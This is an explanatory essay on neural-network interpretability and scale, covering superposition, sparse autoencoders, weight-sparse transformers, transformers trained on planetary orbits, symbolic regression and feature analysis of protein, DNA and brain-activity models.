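The next layer reads off a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's row, adding the products and turning a negative sum into zero. For a picture of a car, the car's row gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The rows for cat and bee both give −0.5, which becomes zero. The network has kept three features apart with two units. But a person who looks only at unit 1 cannot tell a car from a bee, and unit 2 is zero for both a cat and an empty picture.

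Superposition works best for rare features, because features interfere with each other when they occur together. A picture containing both a cat and a car gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87, so each feature reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, the activations cancel completely. When each feature independently appears in 1 per cent of pictures, only about 1 per cent of the pictures that contain any of them contain more than one. When each appears in half of all pictures, 57 per cent do.

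With a third unit, each feature could have its own unit, and people could easily interpret all three. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel gave this as one reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to understand. But training could also use the extra room for a fourth feature, such as dogs. The four combinations would point from the centre of a tetrahedron to its corners, and two features that occur together would each read as 0.67 instead of 0.5. This network would represent more features than the one with two units, with less interference between them, but it would still have mixed units.

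The theory therefore doesn't predict a single effect of size on interpretability. Wide layers have room for many extra features, because two random directions in a layer of $d$ units typically overlap by only about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.04 for 768 units. If the task involves few useful features, adding units should eventually reduce the mixing. But if the supply of useful features is practically endless, as it is when predicting text from the whole internet, the network may learn new features as fast as it gains room for them. Superposition would also explain why units become less interpretable during training, since the same number of units has to represent more features, but the survey of 835 networks did not establish this as the cause.

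### Larger models need longer dictionaries

If features are combinations of units, researchers should look for the combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does this. From a list of activations $x$ it computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The entries of $z$ are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than units. Training adjusts $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b$ to make the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ small.

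If the features in the example rarely occur together, an autoencoder with three latents and $k=1$ reconstructs the activations best when each latent matches one row of the table. A car then gives the latents the values −0.5, 1 and −0.5. TopK keeps only the 1, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns it back into the activations −0.5 and 0.87. Nobody has to list the features beforehand. People or language models name each latent afterwards by looking at what activates it.

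Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained autoencoders on a series of language models of increasing size, up to GPT-4, and kept $k$ at 32. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error also fell more slowly as the number of latents grew. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Even 16 million latents therefore left out a good deal of what GPT-4 uses.

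That is evidence about how many features there are, but only weak evidence about how clear each one is. A fixed $k$ also puts a larger model at a disadvantage if more of its features are active at once. And reconstruction error is a poor guide to meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) tried autoencoders on an untrained network with random weights. They reconstructed 59 to 92 per cent of the variation in its activations, similar to the range for two trained networks. But the random network scored at most 0.65 (AUC) at recognising anatomy, compared with about 0.91 for the trained ones.

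A more direct check is whether the labels that people or programs give to latents are accurate. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested published labels for Google's Gemma 3 language models across languages, scripts and rewordings. The main pattern in the 27-billion-parameter model also appeared in the 1-billion and 12-billion models. This gives no sign that labels fail in a new way as models grow, although how often the labels are right could still differ between models.

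The number of latents has become less of an obstacle because language models can name them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system that has written explanations for millions of latents. Working out how the parts interact is harder to automate. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that a full analysis of circuits takes many experiments on individual parts, and that this approach scales poorly with model size. Naming millions of latents also would not answer Ratti and López-Rubio's objection that nobody can follow how hundreds of components act on one another.

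### When more room makes circuits simpler

Another way to avoid mixed meanings is to train a network in which they are less likely to arise. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. About one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest networks. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated calculations.

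For 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense transformers that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another registers which kind it is, and a later layer copies that information to the point where the text ends.

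In another task, the network has to close a list with either one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, so the network should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The network made this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability. Predicting a mistake that nobody had looked for is a stronger test of the explanation than counting connections.

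In experiments by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, larger networks were easier to interpret. Making a network of fixed size sparser simplified its circuits but worsened its predictions. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights simplified its circuits and improved its predictions. The same number of connections was spread over more neurons, so each neuron had fewer of them. Ordinary scaling adds both neurons and nonzero weights, which may be one reason its effect on interpretability is so hard to determine.

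Sparsity can even make single weights meaningful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers, far more than in dense ones. This suggests that single weights usually lack meaning because of how neural networks are trained, rather than because of an inherent property of the networks.

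However, sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They also say that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case the circuits would still be enormous after the mixing was removed.

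### Concepts supplied in advance and concepts nobody has

Researchers can also name a network's parts before training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, drew up a list of more than 33,000 concepts and used a program to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. Just before the model's output, they inserted a layer in which each of these concepts has its own direction. The layer also has directions for unnamed concepts that the model learns, and a remainder for whatever the named and unnamed concepts don't capture.

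They trained models across a roughly thousandfold range of computation. As computation increased, the layer recognised the named concepts more accurately and kept them more separate from the unnamed ones. It also accounted for more of each prediction, and the words each concept promoted were a better match for its name. More parameters mainly improved recognition and separation, while more training text mainly improved the match between names and words. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

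By their measure, the concept layer accounts for 88 per cent of that model's predictions. But this figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. All the measures also describe only the added layer. How the rest of the transformer detects which concepts are present may be as obscure as in any other model.

The results show that one useful kind of interpretability can improve with scale. They also support the link between missing knowledge and limited explanation, because the names came from an enormous effort to decide beforehand which concepts matter. Modellers hope to avoid this kind of work when they use a larger model in place of prior knowledge.

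A neuron might represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. OpenAI's summary lists this possibility separately from mixed meanings, but the two are easy to confuse because nobody can write a good description in either case. Colin and colleagues' tests offer a way to tell them apart. People may learn to point to a consistent but nameless feature in new pictures even though they cannot describe it, whereas a mixed feature should be hard both to point to and to describe.

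In Colin and colleagues' experiment, networks whose features were easier for people to find in pictures also tended to have features that were easier to describe. The correlation between the click scores and a measure of how well the descriptions fitted the pictures was 0.84, so no network stood out for having many features that people could find but not describe. They nevertheless suggest that networks trained on very broad data may develop "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but hard for people to understand.

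Their pictures showed things people already have words for, such as turtles and traffic lights. In science, a network is more likely to learn a concept that people don't yet have. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish between verifying that a network has learned a concept scientists already have, which is usually easy, and discovering one they don't. The size comparisons described here used everyday photographs, ordinary text and computer code, so they provide little evidence about whether larger networks trained on poorly understood physical or biological systems contain more features that scientists have no concept for.

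## What can be read out of a trained model

To test whether people can name a model's features after training, researchers can start with a system they already understand. If they cannot find a known law in a network trained on data that obey it, they have little hope of finding an unknown one. Planetary orbits suit this test. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

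$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. A network that trains only on positions could in principle arrive at either description, or at neither.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a star with up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps of about 2 million kilometres and gave every step its own token, which produced 20 billion tokens of training data. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

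One way to look for Newton's mechanics in this network would be to search its activations for masses or velocities. But a network can contain information that it does not use. Vafa and colleagues therefore studied the network's inductive bias, by looking at how it generalises when it has to learn something new. Their method, the inductive bias probe, has six steps:

1. The researchers specify the state, which is everything that determines the future according to the theory they are testing for. In Newtonian mechanics, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
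2. They create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the quantity to predict is a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, meaning that they train it a little further. This gives 100 slightly different networks.
4. They run all 100 networks on the same new orbits.
5. For many pairs of orbits, they measure how far apart the predictions are, averaged over the networks.
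6. They repeat the procedure with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input, and compare the results.

Apart from its sign, the measure in step 5 is

$$d(x_i,x_j)=\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\hat m_D$ is the network fine-tuned on dataset $D$, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two orbits. If the two are in nearly the same state, the oracle gives them nearly the same prediction whatever the weighted sum is, so $d$ is close to zero. A network that generalises according to Newtonian mechanics should produce about the same values of $d$ as the oracle.

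This network did not. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force. Given the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula, to summarise its predictions in terms of $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$. The search returned five different formulas for five samples of solar systems. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

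The comparison with the oracle is not quite fair, because the oracle receives the planet's mass. That mass cannot be inferred from the positions, since a planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on it. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths together determine both masses. The search still returned the wrong law, $F\propto m_1/e^r$, so missing information does not explain the failure.

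Experiments by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello provide a better explanation. A transformer trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move, but its copies did not generalise according to the position on the board. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Different boards can allow the same moves, and the model had been trained only to predict moves. Similarly, a network trained on orbits learns to predict positions along the orbit, which it can do without calculating a force.

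They also tried three language models from 2025, whose training text certainly included Newton's law. The prompt gave each model the positions from a simulated orbit and ten true force values, but did not identify the values as forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other 440 points were poor. Newer models may do better, but the test shows that a model can fail to apply a relevant concept it has available, much as earthquake scientists had not applied the von Mises criterion to aftershocks.

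### Newton's forces or Kepler's ellipses

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the same trained network. It represents each token by 768 numbers, and they searched for the weighted sum that best reproduces the token's true coordinate. The fit had an $R^2$ of about 0.86. Since the tokens evenly cover a range of 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), the typical error is about 11 units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Calculating forces with an inverse-square law requires accurate distances. However, a weighted sum can miss a map that the network stores in a more complicated form. The accuracy of the predicted orbits also suggests that later layers compensate for some of the distortion.

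Liu and colleagues blame the tokens. Before training, the numbers for each token are random, so two neighbouring positions are as unrelated as two distant ones. The network has to learn the order of 7,000 places from the data. In a simpler test with sine waves, the error in the learned map followed

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

where $V$ is the number of different tokens and $D$ the amount of training data. Doubling $V$ therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Extra parameters helped very little. Using more numbers to represent each token improved the map up to about eight numbers, and then the improvement stopped. With 7,000 different tokens, 768 numbers each were no better than 32 and possibly worse, but reducing the vocabulary to 128 tokens improved the map dramatically.

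They then made three changes to the training of a transformer on simulated orbits. The first was to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, which makes nearby positions similar from the start. Small errors now built up as the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The second change, adding random noise to the past positions during training, mostly fixed this because the network learned to correct for such errors.

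Finally, they shortened the network's memory. For a small time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position from the last two:

$$\vec r_{\text{next}}\approx2\,\vec r-\vec r_{\text{previous}}-(\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,\vec r}{\|\vec r\|^3}$$

Here $M$ is the mass of the sun, which is at the origin. The last term is the force per unit of the planet's mass, multiplied by $(\Delta t)^2$, and is the only part that requires more than addition and subtraction. A network that receives only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to this term. With a hundred positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse through all of them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues searched the internal activations for weighted sums that match the quantities used in either method.

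| Positions in memory | $R^2$ for forces | $R^2$ for the ellipse's dimensions and direction | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | more accurate |

Using ordinary coordinates, one of the three changes, assumes that nearby places behave alike, which holds in most of physics. It also restores information that Vafa and colleagues' tokens had removed, since a list of unrelated tokens hides the order of the positions. Training with noise, another of the changes, adds no prior knowledge about planets.

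The short memory is much more specific. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation of motion is second order, so position and velocity determine the future. That was a large part of what Newton had to find out. The network still had to learn the inverse-square law, so the result is a real success for training. But a modeller who didn't know the equation's order would probably not have obtained it, because choosing the memory length by test error would have led to a memory of a hundred positions and a model that fits ellipses.

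The task was also easier than the original one because all the orbits belonged to suns of equal mass, so the force per unit mass depended only on position. Finding a quantity in the activations also does not show that the network would use it on a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe measures. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of search requires knowing what to look for. They looked for forces and ellipses because Newton and Kepler had already described them.

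Both networks represent something true about orbits, and the one with Kepler's description predicts better, so prediction error cannot identify the features that explain most. Similarly, The Transmitter points out that Newton's theory was hardly more accurate than earlier theories, but it covered planets, falling apples and tides with a single law. A scientist who wants that kind of generality has to test a model on more than the task it was trained for.

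### Counting variables that nobody can name

The results of the orbit studies could be checked against a known answer. For systems without one, Chen and colleagues developed a method that estimates from a video how many variables describe the motion. Their network first learns to predict the next two frames from the last two, passing everything through a middle layer far smaller than the frames. The method then estimates the number of variables from how the middle layer's values are spread out. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours on a flat surface, and about sixteen times as many in a four-dimensional space. The growth in the number of neighbours therefore gives the dimension, even if the surface is curved and sits inside a space with many more dimensions. A second network then compresses the middle layer to that many numbers.

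Six of their systems had a known answer. The estimates below come from the appendix by Chen and colleagues.

| System | True number | Estimate | Nearest whole number | Nearest even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object moving in a circle | 2 | 2.19 | 2 | 2 |
| Spiral chemical wave | 2 | 2.16 | 2 | 2 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2 | 2 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 5 | 4 |
| Desk toy with two swinging sticks | 4 | 4.89 | 5 | 4 |
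| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 5.34 | 5 | 6 |

Chen and colleagues round to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs. This gives the right answer every time, but ordinary rounding would have been wrong for the last three systems, so half of the successes depend on a fact about mechanics that did not come from the video. The method also returned 8 variables for an inflatable "air dancer", 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. Nobody knows the true numbers for these, and the argument about pairs is less convincing for a flame than for a pendulum.

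The variables were harder to identify than to count. Columbia Engineering (2022), in its announcement of the work, reports that two of the four variables for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. Even so, the four variables together were enough to make good predictions.

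When the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones each time. This is expected because more than one set of variables can describe the same system, as with the delayed measurements in Takens's theorem. Two of the variables may therefore have no name because each mixes several quantities, rather than because they represent anything new.

People can recover quantities they already know about from a model's learned variables. Chen and colleagues supplied true values for 30 per cent of their data and trained a small network to calculate those quantities from the learned variables. For the single pendulum, the network's average error was about 6 degrees for the angle and 43 degrees per second for the angular velocity. However, supplying the true values requires already having the concepts of angle and angular velocity.

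The unnamed variables are still useful for prediction. Predictions over many steps stayed much more stable when Chen and colleagues passed them through the small set of variables, because this removes errors that do not correspond to any possible state of the pendulum. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* later added a requirement that the variables change smoothly over time and learned a rule for how each state leads to the next. Smoothness rules out some awkward descriptions, but it cannot distinguish angle and velocity, for example, from two equally smooth mixtures of them. Martini and colleagues used stronger assumptions about time to find coordinates close to the familiar ones for a single pendulum.

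### From measurements to a formula

Symbolic regression combines named measurements, using operations such as addition, powers and sines, until it finds a short formula that fits. It creates no learned features that people would have to name. People can then read the formula and look for a mechanism behind it.

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, asked when the true formula can be found at all. They score each formula $m$ by its description length, the amount of information needed to write down the formula together with the data:

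$$\mathcal H(m)\approx\tfrac12B(m)-\ln p(m)$$

$B(m)$ grows with the formula's errors and its number of parameters. $p(m)$ is the formula's plausibility before anyone looks at the data, estimated from how often each operation occurs in a collection of existing equations. The best formula has the lowest score, so a complicated formula can be best only if it reduces the errors enough to offset its length.

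Noise makes that harder. Above some level of noise, a simple wrong formula has a lower score than the true one, and then no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. Comparing the true formula with a constant gives an upper limit on the noise, in large datasets approximately

$$s\approx\sqrt{\frac{\langle\delta^2\rangle\,N}{2\Delta+(k-1)\ln N}}$$

where $\langle\delta^2\rangle$ is the variance of the true formula's output, $N$ the number of measurements, $k$ the number of parameters and $\Delta$ the extra length of the formula. In one example with 100 measurements, the method started to miss the true formula when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6. Above 2 it practically always missed it.

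The competitor can also be a straight line instead of a constant. Suppose someone wants to find the pendulum's law from its angular acceleration, which is proportional to $\sin\theta$. A straight line in $\theta$ is simpler and almost as good for small swings. With angles spread evenly over 90 degrees on each side, the best straight line misses the sine curve by more than 600 times as much as it does over 10 degrees. By the same reasoning, the larger swings allow more than 600 times as much noise before the straight line wins. Since the noise limit grows with $\sqrt N$, matching it with small swings alone would take roughly 400,000 times as many measurements. A modeller who suspects that large swings behave differently can avoid needing those extra measurements by releasing the arm from higher up.

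Prior knowledge also enters through $p(m)$. If physicists already consider a sine likely, they can give it a higher plausibility, which reduces $\Delta$. For a formula with one parameter, halving $\Delta$ helps as much as doubling the number of measurements.

The noise limit applies to finding the formula and hardly affects prediction. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that when the noise was high, the selected formulas still predicted about as well as possible, because noise caused most of the error whichever formula they used. When the noise was low, the true formula predicted new points almost perfectly, whereas small neural networks stopped improving because they could only interpolate between training points. The data in these comparisons came from a short formula, which favours a search for short formulas.

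*Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) describes how, near the limit, very different formulas can account for the same data about equally well. Vafa and colleagues conclude from the five laws of gravity they obtained that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But a formula search on poor predictions could return five unrelated formulas even if the errors followed no law at all. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the network's force predictions do not follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that they follow several other laws.

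Researchers could try to combine the two approaches by first letting a network learn variables from video and then searching for a formula that relates them. *Knowledge-Informed Kernel State Reconstruction from Heterogeneous Partial Observations* (2026) warns that extracting formulas from a learned model can degrade or collapse when the data are very noisy or incomplete, because errors in the learned variables carry over into the formula. The choice of variables matters even without noise. The pendulum's law is short when written in terms of its angle, but may be very long when written in terms of an arbitrary mixture of angle and velocity. If the search found a formula for such a mixture, people could calculate with it but would still have to work out what the formula describes.

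### Features in models of proteins, genomes and brains

In biology, researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a long list of features, each rarely active. Someone then has to check whether each feature matches a known concept.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity from 256 mice. It focused on the visual part of the brain because scientists already understand it fairly well. The mice had watched moving stripes, and the autoencoder's features responded to particular directions and speeds more selectively than the transformer's original units did. Other features matched the genetic type of the recorded neurons, which the transformer had not been trained to predict. Switching off the features for a property impaired the model's handling of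 it, which is better evidence than a correlation that the model relies on those features. The autoencoder reduced accuracy on the stripes from about 45 per cent to a little over 40.

All the names came from labels the experimenters already had. The Transmitter describes such work as somewhat ironic, since scientists now need scientific models of their scientific models.

The name of a known concept can also be a useful label for a feature without describing exactly what the feature responds to. Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA, has a feature that its developers associated with prophages, viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this feature on other genomes. In some it was active in just the right places, and in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. As a prophage detector it scored 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect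 and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2 to find prophages.

Protein models offer the best view of how many features have no name. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) trained an autoencoder with 40,960 features on a version of ESM2. They compared these features with 270 motifs, short stretches of protein with a known function, from a database biologists compiled by experiment. Of these motifs, 114 closely matched at least one feature, and 146 features matched in total. One feature, for example, is most active at the amino acid that a certain family of enzymes modifies.

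Hou and colleagues interpreted ESM2 with the help of some prior knowledge that its builders had not needed for prediction. They added a training penalty that encourages features to be active in neighbouring positions, because motifs usually occupy neighbouring positions in a protein. The feature that best matched a typical motif then distinguished positions inside the motif from positions outside it 88 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for an ordinary autoencoder.

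The 146 matched features are fewer than 1 in 250 of the total. The others are not necessarily discoveries, since about 400 features are active almost exclusively at one kind of amino acid, which is easy to describe and not very interesting, and 106 match larger known structures by a looser standard. But 6,421 features are active over connected stretches about as long as a motif, and the database contains only about 350 motifs, so some of these features may represent patterns that biologists have not catalogued.

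Some features are useful even if they have no individual names. Hou and colleagues used laboratory measurements to select 1,404 features related to how stably a protein folds. Predictions using only these features had a median rank correlation of 0.61 with measured stability, also for proteins not used in the selection, compared with 0.44 when using all features. Hou and colleagues then designed proteins that should be more stable, but evaluated them only on a computer.

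*RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that predicts the shapes and functions of proteins, and checks the model's features for matches among more than 9,000 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database maintained by experts. In one version of the model, 13.7 per cent of the features matched a concept closely enough to be labelled, compared with 1.1 per cent of an untrained set of features. Most of the labelled features detect a known family of proteins or part of a protein.

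But the share of labelled features is a poor measure of how much biology a model has learned. In ESM-C, the protein language model that supplies RumiFold's input, the share is higher, at 21.3 per cent. Yet only 17 of 141 known kinds of binding site have their own feature in ESM-C, compared with 32 in RumiFold before it trained on protein functions. Learning to fold proteins apparently produced more features specific to one kind of site, and also more features with no label.

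Much higher figures are possible if a description counts as a name. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports detailed descriptions of all 16,384 features of an autoencoder, written by GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. The gap between 13.7 and 100 per cent partly reflects different models and autoencoders, but also different standards. A feature may match nothing in a database, but a language model asked to describe it will usually write something. The language model also uses the existing vocabulary of biology, so it is likely to give a new kind of feature the name of the nearest familiar one.

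*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes closest to a discovery. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and drug developers want them to withstand heat. Some of the features that accompany high melting temperatures matched known stabilising factors, such as chemical bonds that hold the chain together. Others marked amino acids that nobody had previously linked to stability, which for now are only candidate stabilising factors. Experts had to interpret the features by hand, and they had reason to take the unfamiliar ones seriously because known factors appeared alongside them.

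### From a candidate to a concept

None of the features described here is both new and confirmed by a laboratory experiment. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026, and experiments take time, so it is too early to conclude that such features are rare. Their absence here does show that discovering a feature requires different things from recognising one.

Recognition requires a list of candidate concepts. Physicists supplied forces and ellipses, biologists supplied motifs and binding sites, and a search then found which ones a model had learned. The list can include thousands of concepts that turn out not to matter, so people do not have to know beforehand which ones are relevant, as with the aftershock network. But even if the right concept is on the list, recognition may fail when a network can solve the training task without that concept, as in the first orbit study.

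Discovery also requires separating features of the system from accidents of training, and restarting the program can help. Every run on the double pendulum found about the same number of variables, so that number probably describes the pendulum. The variables themselves changed between runs, so at least some of their form was arbitrary. A protein feature that appears in only one of several autoencoders might also be arbitrary. A feature that recurs across them deserves a closer look, although a bias in the data or the method could also make it recur.

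Changing the system is a stronger test. If a feature marks certain amino acids as stabilising, biologists can replace them and measure the protein's melting temperature. The result gives the feature a meaning independent of existing labels, much as mathematicians gave meaning to the natural slope of a knot by proving a theorem about it. Repeating this experiment thousands of times would be slow, and Hou and colleagues' autoencoder alone has more than 6,000 features that are active over connected stretches and match no catalogued motif.
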